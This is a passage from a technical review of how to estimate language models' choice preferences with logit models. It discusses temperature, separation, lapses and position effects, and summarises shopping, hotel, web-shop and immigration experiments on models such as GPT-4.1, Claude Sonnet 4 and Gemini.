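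Noise can also vary between tasks within an experiment, for example because some show more options than others. This can make a chooser with stable preferences look inconsistent. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* uses a heteroskedastic logit, in which the scale depends on the type of task and its place in the survey. For language models that see each task in a fresh conversation, the number of options and the length of the descriptions would be more useful predictors of noise.

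### Temperature

When a language model answers with a single letter, the researcher controls one source of noise exactly. Temperature T divides every logit before the model converts them into probabilities, so the log-odds of A over B are

ln(P_A / P_B) = (u_A − u_B) / T

where u_A and u_B are the two logits. Buchanan and Foster show that this sampling rule is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to each logit and picking the highest total. Changing the temperature therefore rescales every weight but leaves the dollar values alone. For the same reason, running the tasks at several temperatures teaches the researcher nothing new about trade-offs.

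The formula requires the model to sample from all tokens. Many services offer a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. With top-p at 0.9, the model would choose a room with a probability of 92% every time. Buchanan and Foster set it to 1, which switches it off.

The formula also fails if the model reasons before it answers. Temperature then affects every token of the reasoning, and a room's share is the total probability of the lines of reasoning that end in choosing it. Suppose the model considers the view first 40% of the time, the price first 30% and the refund first 30%. It chooses Room B when it starts with the view and Room A otherwise.

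| Temperature | Room A's share | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature favours the most common single opening, which leads to Room B, even though most of the reasoning at temperature 1 leads to Room A. The preference itself depends on the temperature here, so rescaling the weights cannot correct for it. The remedy is to run the experiment at the temperature that the assistant's users get. Abels and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 but used the choices to estimate separately how consistent each model was.

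### Location

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the researcher has to fix a zero point for every attribute. If breakfast can be none, continental or full, weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 predict the same choices as weights of 5, 5.3 and 5.9. Researchers usually set the weight of one level, called the reference level, to zero.

The same applies to constants for whole options, so *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) subtracts the utility of one base option from all the others. A list of eight hotels can have only seven separate position bonuses, each measured relative to the remaining position.

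If the researcher doesn't fix a zero point, some programs drop a column or report that they can't invert the information matrix. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) notes that an optimization library may instead return an arbitrary estimate without any warning.

The choice of reference level can also make comparisons between groups misleading. These made-up weights describe one model's choices for two kinds of user, assuming equal noise for both.

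| User and reference level | None | Continental | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business traveller, relative to none | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Student, relative to none | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Business traveller, relative to full | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Student, relative to full | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first two rows suggest that the model values both kinds of breakfast more highly for the student. The last two suggest that it values continental breakfast equally for both users and differs between them only in how it values having no breakfast. Both pairs of rows describe the same preferences, so it's clearer to report the steps between levels. Going from none to continental is worth 0.3 for the business traveller and 0.9 for the student, and going from continental to full is worth 0.6 for both.

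Anything that is the same for every option in a task cancels out, so an experiment can't estimate a weight on the user's budget, but it can estimate how the budget changes the weight on price.

### When one attribute predicts every choice

Suppose a language model chooses the cheaper room in all 50 tasks, each with a price gap of $50. In a logit model with only a price weight, the log-likelihood is −15.7 at a weight of −0.02 per dollar, −0.34 at −0.1 and −0.002 at −0.2. It keeps rising towards zero as the weight becomes more negative, so no finite weight fits best. This is called separation, and it happened with one persona in Reusens and colleagues' hotel experiment, where price alone predicted every choice.

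Separation occurs whenever some combination of weights puts the chosen option ahead in every task, even if no single attribute is decisive. It typically produces a huge estimated weight and an even larger standard error, both of which change when the researcher runs the estimation longer.

The data can identify trade-offs even when a model chooses without noise. If the model takes the harbour view at every premium up to $50 and refuses it at $70 and above, the estimated logit weights diverge, but the choices still place the view's value between $50 and $70. Five more tasks, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow that range to less than a dollar.

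Penalized estimation keeps the weights finite. In the example with 50 tasks, a common version, which David Firth proposed in 1993, adds half a choice of the cheaper room and half a choice of the more expensive one. The estimated log-odds of choosing the cheaper room are then ln(50.5 / 0.5) = 4.6, which gives a price weight of −0.092 per dollar. If the model always chose the cheaper room in 500 tasks, the estimated weight would be −0.138, so its size depends on the number of tasks as well as on the model.

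If the model's chance of picking the cheaper room were below about 94%, it would have less than a 5% chance of picking that room 50 times in a row. The size of the price weight is therefore probably at least 0.056 per dollar, and the data set no upper limit on it.

Abels and colleagues avoid the problem for the weights by requiring their absolute values to sum to one. A separate parameter, called precision, describes how closely the choices follow the utilities. When choices are perfectly predictable, only the precision could grow without limit, and a prior distribution keeps its estimate finite.

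### A lexicographic rule or a large weight

A model that always picks the cheaper room may be weighing every attribute and giving price a very large weight, or it may be following a lexicographic rule. Under such a rule, the model compares the options on one attribute and considers the next only to break ties.

When attributes have few levels, a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule can be impossible to tell apart. With three yes-or-no attributes and no noise, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce exactly the same choices as a lexicographic rule, because each attribute outweighs all the later ones combined.

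To distinguish a lexicographic rule on price from a large but finite price weight, the researcher needs tasks in which the rooms differ very little in price and a lot in everything else. If the model's weights make the view, refund and club access together equivalent to $200, it will switch to the more expensive room once the gap is below $200. Under a lexicographic rule, it will still choose the cheaper room when the gap is $1. This choice only shows that the other attributes are together worth less than $1, but the distinction makes no practical difference to a traveller.

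Tasks with equal prices also help distinguish a lexicographic chooser from a model that ignores everything but price. The lexicographic chooser will choose by the view or the refund, while the price-only model will choose at random or by position.

### What the noise means when answers never change

At temperature zero, a language model usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same task. A fitted logit model may still give Room A a 60% probability. This means that the language model picks the room with those advantages in about 60% of pairs with the same attribute differences but different wording or other details, not that it would pick Room A in six out of ten repeats of the same task.

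Buchanan and Foster read any scatter around the fitted weights in the open models as a sign that the utility formula is incomplete, because those models' logits are fixed once the prompt is fixed. For most of the commercial models, they had to sample repeated answers at temperature 1, so the scatter there also includes real randomness.

When the noise comes from attributes the formula leaves out, the scale of the weights depends on which attributes it includes. Suppose a harbour view has a weight of 1.2 and price a weight of −0.02 per dollar. The hotels in each pair also differ in neighbourhood, which adds 2 to the utility of one of them at random. At equal prices, the hotel with the view then wins 64% of the time, instead of the 77% it would win if the neighbourhoods were equally good. If the researcher doesn't record neighbourhood, the estimated weight of the view falls to 0.56, and the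 weight of a $50 saving falls from 1.0 to 0.45. The view still appears to be worth about $62, close to the true $60.

Two studies of the same language model can report different raw weights just because one included more attributes. If the language model almost always makes the same choice when a question is repeated, but the logit model mispredicts a fifth of the choices, those errors come from something the logit formula leaves out rather than from randomness.

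### Lapses and habits

A language model may ignore the options in some tasks. Suppose it picks at random in 20% of tasks and otherwise follows a logit model with weights of 1.2 on the harbour view and −0.02 per dollar.

| Advantage of the better room | Share without lapses | Share with lapses | Log-odds without lapses | Log-odds with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 77% | 71% | 1.20 | 0.92 |
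| $50 cheaper | 73% | 68% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| $200 cheaper | 98% | 89% | 4.00 | 2.05 |

Lapses shrink large differences more than small ones. If the researcher estimates the price weight from gaps of $50, the estimated value of the view is $59, close to the true $60. With gaps of $200, the estimate is $90. Taking ratios doesn't remove this error, because lapses shrink the two weights by different proportions.

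Because of lapses, the better room here is chosen at most 90% of the time, however large its advantage. Pairs with an obvious winner are therefore the best source of information about lapses, even though they are nearly useless for estimating trade-offs.

A model that is merely imprecise picks the better option more often as the difference in utility grows. If it does so 80% of the time at one difference, it will do so 98% of the time when the difference is three times as large. A model that lapses and chooses at random in 40% of tasks, but otherwise always picks the better option, will stay at 80%.

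Researchers can distinguish a habit of picking the first option from random lapses if they report the two orders separately, but not if they average over them. Suppose a model takes the first room in 30% of tasks regardless of content, and otherwise picks the better room 80% of the time. It then picks the better room 86% of the time when that room is listed first and 56% when it is listed second, for an average of 71%. If the model instead chose at random in 30% of tasks, it would pick the better room 71% of the time in either position.

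Such a habit also differs from a fixed bonus for the first position, which stops mattering when the second room is far better. The habit still gives the first room 30% of the choices in that case. Averaging Room A's log-odds over the two orders, as Buchanan and Foster do to correct for position, removes a bonus completely, but for the habit in this example it gives 1.03 instead of the true 1.39.

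Studies of people can often ignore the position of the options. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care* tested whether respondents in eight European countries favoured the programme on the left or the right, found that they didn't, and dropped the position term.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels and colleagues' model estimates preferences, imprecision and lapses at the same time. For a single choice among n options, the probability of picking option i is

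Pᵢ = (1 − q) · exp(λVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λVⱼ) + q / n

Vᵢ is the utility of option i, λ is the precision and q is the lapse rate. When precision is low, a model mostly confuses options of similar utility, while a lapse is as likely to produce the worst option as the best. A data set with both small and large differences in utility therefore has information about λ and q.

The researchers applied this to three games with up to five rounds, in which a language model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common pot. The prompt disclosed the rule the other player would follow. The weights covered the two players' earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Because later rounds matter in these games, the statistical model also had parameters for discounting future outcomes, planning only one round ahead and repeating the previous action. In hotel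 tasks, a term for list position would be more useful than one for repetition.

The experiment used 500 scenarios per game. With each persona it received, each language model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. The repeats help to estimate precision and lapses, and the variety of scenarios helps to estimate the weights.

Estimating both the preferences and the errors improved predictions of choices in new scenarios. The full model did better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed almost error-free choices, and better than a version that estimated errors but fixed the preferences at the values the persona instructions were meant to produce.

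A fitted model that predicts better may still divide behaviour incorrectly between preferences and decision-making. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two jointly doesn't separate them uniquely. A small contribution could mean that the language model cares little about the other player, plans badly or discounts future benefits. A one-off hotel choice doesn't involve planning or future benefits, so the separation should be easier there. The prior distribution also matters when data are scarce. Their prior has an average lapse rate of 20%, and without tasks with an obviously best option, an estimate could stay near that figure.

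### Attributes the model never looked at

So far, the options have all been in the prompt. A shopping agent that has to open pages or call tools may never see some of the attributes, so a weight near zero can mean that it didn't look. Suppose an agent checks the cancellation terms in a quarter of tasks. It picks the room with free cancellation 77% of the time when it checks and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The overall share is 57%, which gives a logit weight of 0.27, compared with 1.2 in the tasks where it checks.

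Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab to study this, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. Eight language models had to request each piece of information about coffee products before choosing one. The researchers varied whether each request cost a simulated $10, and whether the goal was vague or asked for the lowest price by weight. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

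| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't request the package weight or the cents part of the price. With the whole price in one field, they could still skip the package weight.

The models seem to have favoured low unit prices when the information was free, but not enough to inspect it when inspection was costly. The evidence for this preference is the 89% under free inspection, where the goal was the same as in the vague, costly condition. An analyst who saw only the final choices in the costly condition could therefore underestimate how much unit price mattered to the models.

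Not paying can also be sensible. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a cost-aware agent as one that stops buying information when the information's expected value falls below its price. A $10 fee to learn the weight of a bag of coffee could easily exceed what the shopper would save. The 29% is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment, but it shows that an attribute weight estimated at one inspection price may not apply at another.

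Tool-Lab's record of requests reveals the problem. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) explains that psychologists have long collected similar records from people with Mouselab, which hides the payoffs of gambles until the participant clicks on them. A shopping agent's log of tool calls likewise shows which information the agent requested.

Estimating an attribute's weight only from the tasks in which the agent looked at it can bias the estimate, because those tasks are not a random sample. For example, an agent may check the cancellation terms mainly when two rooms are otherwise close. A better approach is to show the terms up front in a random half of the tasks and compare the two halves.

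Researchers can also design the experiment to avoid this problem. Allouah and colleagues put all the information the agent needed on the search results page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) prompts the agent to visit every open tab and store useful details in its memory. Both approaches measure how the agent weighs information once it has it. If an agent normally skims, a hotel would also need to know how often the agent opens its page.

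### Different formulas, same choices

The logit model assumes a formula for utility, and several formulas can fit the same answers. Suppose a language model picks a room with a harbour view over one with a city view 77% of the time when both cost $200, and 55% of the time when the harbour view costs $250 and the city view $200. All four formulas in this table fit both results exactly, but they give different predictions for three further tasks.

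| Formula | $250 room over $200 room, both city view | $300 harbour view over $200 city view | $450 harbour view over $400 city view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 27% | 31% | 55% |
| Percentage differences in price count | 27% | 35% | 66% |
| Fixed penalty for any room above $225 | 27% | 55% | 77% |
| No price weight, but the view counts for less above $225 | 50% | 55% | 55% |

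The first new task varies the price but not the view, so it distinguishes the interaction in the last row from the other formulas. The second distinguishes the fixed penalty from the two formulas in which the effect of price keeps growing. Telling those two formulas apart takes at least 75 answers with the third task and about 500 with the second.

With some curved utility formulas, a moderate preference for a safe option over a risky one can fit both a moderate and an extreme degree of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster cite a 2018 result by Apesteguia and Ballester that explains why. In some standard formulas, the difference in utility between the two options shrinks towards zero when risk aversion becomes very high. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by using a formula in which the difference changes linearly with risk aversion.

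No experiment can rule out every formula, so the extra tasks should cover the choices the assistant will face. If a booking site's rooms cost between $200 and $250, it hardly matters whether the model responds to price differences in dollars or in percentages. If prices range from $80 to $900, a weight estimated around $200 could be badly wrong for the most expensive rooms.

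## What studies of recommending models have found

Most choice experiments on recommending models involve shopping or travel, where every option has a price and weights can be converted into money.

### Eight products on a shopping page

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES and had language models buy from it. The model received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, explained its reasoning and put one product in the cart. The shop covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and each model saw 500 randomized pages per category.

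On each page, the products appeared in a new random order with newly drawn prices, ratings and review counts. Prices typically moved by up to about a third. A rating could move by up to 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could appear with any rating from 4.1 to 4.9. Between one and four products had a "Sponsored" tag, another had the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, and one had a tag saying that few units remained.

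The logit model had this utility formula:

U = position + badges + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + θ + ε

θ is the separate constant for each product. Because price enters as a logarithm, a 10% increase has the same effect on a tube of toothpaste as on a washing machine, which allows one price weight for all eight categories. These are the weights from August 2025:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
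|---|---|---|---|
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| Overall Pick | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Sponsored | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Few remaining | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Top row, against bottom row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1, against column 4 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2, against column 4 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
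| Column 3, against column 4 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |

A badge's monetary value is the price increase that cancels the utility it adds. For Claude Sonnet 4, adding the Overall Pick badge and multiplying the price by λ leaves a product's utility unchanged when 1.060 − 1.623 ln λ = 0, so λ = exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92. The badge therefore offsets a 92% price increase. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

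| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Sponsored tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest values depend heavily on the formula. Only about 1.5% of random draws from the experiment's price distribution raised a price by 92% or more, so there was little direct evidence about how Claude responds to such increases.

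The price weights imply that a 1% price increase cuts a small product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. The models' responses to position differed much more than their responses to price. If all eight products were identical, the weights imply that the one in the top left corner would get 37% of GPT-4.1's choices, 13% of Gemini's and 11% of Claude's, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Claude would most often choose the product in the second column of the top row, at 27%.

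The Sponsored tag has a negative weight when products in the same position are compared, but an ad that also moved a product from the bottom row to the top would still make all three models more likely to recommend it. With Gemini, the net gain would be worth only about 4% in price.

Sellers can also change the listing. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 saw the page and every product's sales, then rewrote one product's title under instructions not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most individual changes were not significant, but the gains were large in a quarter of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. One iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

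These shares apply to a market in which the model makes the purchase. If it only recommends products, the customer's own preferences also affect what is bought. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) therefore uses one set of weights for which products the AI shows and another for which of those the customer buys.

### Updates, instructions and text-only lists

While the ACES experiments were under way, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues then repeated part of the work with the same products. The weight on the top row went from −0.07 to +0.59, and the most often chosen office lamp and toilet paper both changed. One Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although its listing had not changed.

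A model can also change while its name stays the same. Between early August and late September 2025, the top-row weight of the official Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659. Combined with a slightly weaker price weight, this raised the value of a top-row position from 17% to 40% of the price. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model to ignore position and judge products only on their description, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". The other added that the user was price sensitive. This table converts the September estimates into price-equivalents.

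| | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| Top row, GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Top row, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |
| Overall Pick, Claude Sonnet 4 | +79% | +48% | 0% |
| Overall Pick, GPT-4.1 | +64% | +39% | +1% |
| Overall Pick, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +205% | +107% | +4% |

Allouah and colleagues report no significant change in the position weights of Claude and GPT-4.1 after the first instruction. But Claude's weight for the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably helped a little. The instruction also reduced the value of the Overall Pick badge in all three models, possibly because of the word "perhaps".

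Mentioning a price-sensitive user had a much larger effect. It multiplied the price weight by 3.2 for Claude and by 5.8 for GPT-4.1, and it reduced the weight on ratings in every model. A change of scale alone would have moved all the weights in the same direction, so the instruction changed the trade-offs between attributes. It also made position worth far less money.

Position and badges still mattered when the models received the products as a structured text list with no page layout or images. The Overall Pick badge was worth more in this format, at 168% for Claude, 178% for GPT-4.1 and 253% for Gemini. The discount needed to offset a Sponsored tag rose from 14% to 53% for GPT-4.1. This may be because the list has a true-or-false field for each tag on every product, which is harder to overlook than a small label in a screenshot.

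In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues extended the work to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. These models were also more likely to choose products that were cheaper, better rated, more reviewed or endorsed by the shop, and less likely to choose sponsored listings. They still differed in which positions they favoured. The poster gives no weights, so it doesn't show whether the trade-offs grew larger or smaller.

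### Hotel rooms and human guests

Reusens and colleagues took their human estimates from Masiero, Heo and Pan's 2015 study of hotel guests. They gave 240 pairs of rooms to Llama 3.3 70B, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the prompt, they told the models that the user relied on the assistant to make all their decisions.

Their logit model had one weight for each of the seven attributes and a constant for the second room. They standardized the attributes first, so each weight shows the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Converting the weights into Hong Kong dollars requires undoing this. The five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, have a standard deviation of 565.7, and a yes-or-no attribute that is present half the time has one of 0.5. Gemini's weights were 9.94 on club access and −13.25 on price, so its valuation of club access was

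(9.94 / 13.25) × (565.7 / 0.5) ≈ HK$849

GPT-4o's weights were 3.72 on club access and −3.12 on price, which imply a willingness to pay of HK$1,349 for access. Gemini's weight on club access was 2.7 times as large, but its weight on price was 4.2 times as large, so its implied willingness to pay was lower, at HK$849. Doubling the noise in Gemini's choices would halve both its weights and leave this estimate unchanged.

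| Value in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Guests valued the view most, but each model's choices implied a higher value for club access than for the view. All three models' choices also implied a much higher value for free cancellation than the guests' did. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference point rather than correct answers, which seems right because the figures come from guests of a single hotel more than a decade ago. Adjusting for inflation would raise the guests' values to HK$909 for the view and HK$515 for club access, but the overall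 pattern would stay the same.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the two rooms in each pair swapped. Gemini's values changed only modestly, with club access falling to HK$725. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193. Order may not explain all of these changes. In the first run, GPT-4o's weight on the view was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a dollar value based on such a weight can change a lot between runs.

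The constant for the second room is a better measure of order bias. Converted into money, it implies that being listed first was worth about HK$960 in one of Llama's runs and HK$660 in the other. For Gemini, being listed first was worth only about HK$100 and HK$150, even though its constants were larger than Llama's. GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room, by about HK$20 and HK$130.

Three paraphrases of the room descriptions had little effect on Gemini's values and a larger effect on GPT-4o's. Llama's values varied so much that some estimates for the view, the club and the smartphone were negative. With a new random set of 240 pairs, the models ranked the same in stability, with Gemini the most stable. Quoting prices in US dollars or raising the temperature to 0.7 had less effect, although Llama's estimates from single runs at the higher temperature varied widely.

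Longer descriptions had a more consistent effect. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access in all three models. Adding that the harbour had beautiful sunsets and boats belonging to famous people nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama.

The longer description reverses the comparison with people. With the short description, the values of the view estimated from GPT-4o's and Llama's choices were less than half the guests' value, averaged over both orders. With the long one, they were higher than the guests' value. Some increase is reasonable because the extra sentence describes a better view, but a hotel can add that sentence for free.

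### Where the hotel valuations break down

Examples of a user's past choices can move the values further. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to 6.4 times its original level for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Three examples of cheap choices generally lowered the values.

Telling the models about the user had the most extreme effects. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's implied value of club access was HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Like GPT-4o's high value for the same traveller, this mainly reflects a price weight close to zero, which is reasonable given that the company was paying.

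For the student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and GPT-4o and Llama did so in more than 95% of tasks. The few exceptions made it possible to estimate finite weights for GPT-4o and Llama, but some had implausible signs. Llama's estimated value for club access, for example, was −HK$190.

When Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini both the business traveller and the three expensive examples, its price weight became positive. This made the dollar value of every amenity negative, because the formula for willingness to pay divides by the price weight. They interpret this as economically incoherent. But the examples showed a user who always took the more expensive room, and a model that continued this pattern would produce a positive price weight. The choices may have followed the prompt quite well, even though willingness to pay no longer usefully described them.

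The researchers excluded four smaller models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku) because of the choices they made when given no information about the user. The logit model explained these choices poorly, the choices favoured the first room regardless of its attributes, or the price weights were positive. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room. The conclusion that language models have interpretable willingness to pay therefore applies only to the larger models, and it depends on the prompt even for them.

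### Real listings in a web shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in over 80,000 trials. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. A system called ABxLab edited the web pages before the agent saw them.

The pages showed 50 pairs of real listings from the same category. The two ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the higher price was at most 50% above the lower. In two thirds of the trials, one product also had a nudge, a short sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" A regression then estimated how many percentage points a product gained from being viewed first, having the higher rating, being cheaper or having a nudge.

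Prices and ratings were not random in the original pairs, so a cheaper product might also have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore selected new pairs with equal ratings, and then also edited the pages to make the prices equal. These are the results for five of the models and for people:

| Effect in percentage points | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
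|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | – | 10 | – |

Once the two prices were edited to be equal, the product that had originally been cheaper no longer had a significant advantage with any model. The agents had evidently been responding to the price itself rather than to something else about cheap products.

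The researchers suggest that the agents use a hierarchy, with ratings first and price mattering mainly when ratings are equal. GPT-5's price effect rises from 25 points when ratings differ to 76 when they are equal, but this is not strong evidence of a hierarchy, because an ordinary logit model produces nearly the same jump. Consider a model that adds 2 to the cheaper product's utility and 3 to the better-rated product's. With equal ratings, the cheaper product wins 88% of the time and the other 12%, a difference of 76 points. When ratings differ, the better-rated product wins 99% of the time if it is also cheaper and 73% if it isn't, a difference of 26 points. Price has the same weight in both cases, but it changes the probabilities less when ratings already strongly favor one product.

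Another experiment gives better evidence against a simple weighted sum. The researchers systematically varied the size of the differences between two products, and making one twice as expensive or rating it a full point higher had only modest effects for most models. This fits a rule based mainly on which product is cheaper or better rated, with little weight on the size of the difference. The ACES formula, in which every extra tenth of a star adds the same utility, would then overstate the effect of large rating differences.

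When the user was said to value expert recommendations highly, the agents nearly always followed the nudge and mostly stopped responding to price and ratings. The nudge had almost no effect when the user was said to distrust experts.

The most effective nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and the second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". A real recommendation from a review site would be a sensible reason to choose a product, and two items for the price of one is a large discount for anyone who wants both.

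People seemed much less sensitive than the models. Thirty participants each made 50 choices on the same set of trials, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect. Averaged over the four attributes, the effect was about 7 points for people, compared with 13 to 31 points for the models.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it sets a group of people with different tastes against one model at a time. Suppose 55% of people always choose the better-rated product and 45% always choose the other one because they like its design. The average effect of ratings is then 10 points, even though everyone's choice is perfectly predictable. Estimating each person's weights separately would give a fairer comparison, but 50 choices per person is not many for that.

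### Choosing between immigrants

The same problem affects a study outside shopping. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, repeated a well-known experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins in which Americans played immigration officials and chose which of two applicants to admit. They gave 10,000 random pairs of applicants to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, using versions from November 2023 and April 2024. The applicants differed in nine attributes, including education, profession, English skills, country of origin and plans for work.

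The study fitted a logit model, with a weight for every attribute level, to each language model's choices and to the original human data. The language models' weights were mostly far larger than the human ones. This table shows the raw weights and, in brackets, each weight divided by the weight on a college degree, which removes differences in scale.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
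| College degree, against no schooling | 0.92 (1) | 2.22 (1) | 2.41 (1) |
| Job contract, against planning to look for work | 0.61 (0.66) | 2.37 (1.07) | 4.39 (1.82) |
| Doctor, against janitor | 0.74 (0.80) | 1.95 (0.88) | 2.68 (1.11) |
| Interpreter, against fluent English | −0.84 (−0.91) | −2.01 (−0.91) | −1.96 (−0.81) |
| Male, against female | −0.13 (−0.14) | −0.34 (−0.15) | −0.52 (−0.22) |
| From Iraq, against India | −0.63 (−0.68) | −0.09 (−0.04) | 0.36 (0.15) |

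Mao and Zhao report that being a doctor instead of a janitor raises the probability of selection by 35 percentage points among people, 75 with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4. Most of the gap between people and GPT-3.5 arises because GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than those of a large group of people. Relative to the weight on a college degree, GPT-3.5 gave the profession only slightly more weight than people did. Mao and Zhao instead interpret the larger effects as evidence that the models favour privileged groups more than people do.

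Relative to a degree, GPT-4 gave a job contract almost three times the weight that people did, and a difference in noise alone would not produce that gap. The human respondents also heavily penalized Iraqi applicants, while GPT-4 slightly favoured them over Indian ones.

The percentages in the paper compare two applicants who differ in only one attribute. GPT-4 chooses an applicant with a job contract over an otherwise identical one who still has to find work 98.8% of the time. The paper reports the effect as 97.5 points, which is 98.8% minus 1.2%, apart from rounding. The AMCE would be smaller because the pairs in the experiment also differed in education, profession and the other attributes.

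Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models about their choices. GPT-3.5 responded that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but both models' weights favoured women. When asked about applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, the models mentioned extra security checks, yet GPT-4's weights for Iraq and Sudan were positive and significant relative to India. A reader of the interviews would expect a bias against these applicants, but the choices don't show one.

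Mao and Zhao also see respect for procedure in both models. Both penalized applicants who had once entered the US without authorization, and GPT-4 almost always rejected them. The evidence about interpreters is weaker. GPT-3.5's output described using an interpreter as a sign of commitment to effective communication, and the model preferred an interpreter (with a weight of −2.01) to broken English (−2.34). But GPT-4 gave the two almost equal weights (−1.96 for an interpreter and −1.87 for broken English), and people clearly preferred broken English.

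### Hiring and moral dilemmas

There is less evidence on trade-offs in hiring. The studies of candidates' names in the section on rewording measured how often a name changed the decision, but not how much experience would make up for it. The immigration study varied both gender and work experience in the same tasks, so their effects can be compared. For GPT-4, being a woman had a weight of 0.52, about the same as having three to five years of experience instead of one to two (2.20 − 1.70 = 0.50). For GPT-3.5 and for people, being a woman counted a little over 60% as much as that increase in experience. Immigration officials and employers have different aims, so these trade-offs may not hold when the prompt is about filling a job.

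Moral dilemmas have no price attribute, so their weights can only be compared with each other. Mao and Zhao cite Takemoto (2024), who gave language models the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. In such tasks, the weight on age might be expressed as a number of additional lives. A raw comparison with human answers would have the same problem as the immigration study, since a single model usually chooses more consistently than a large and varied group of people.

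### What carries over between studies

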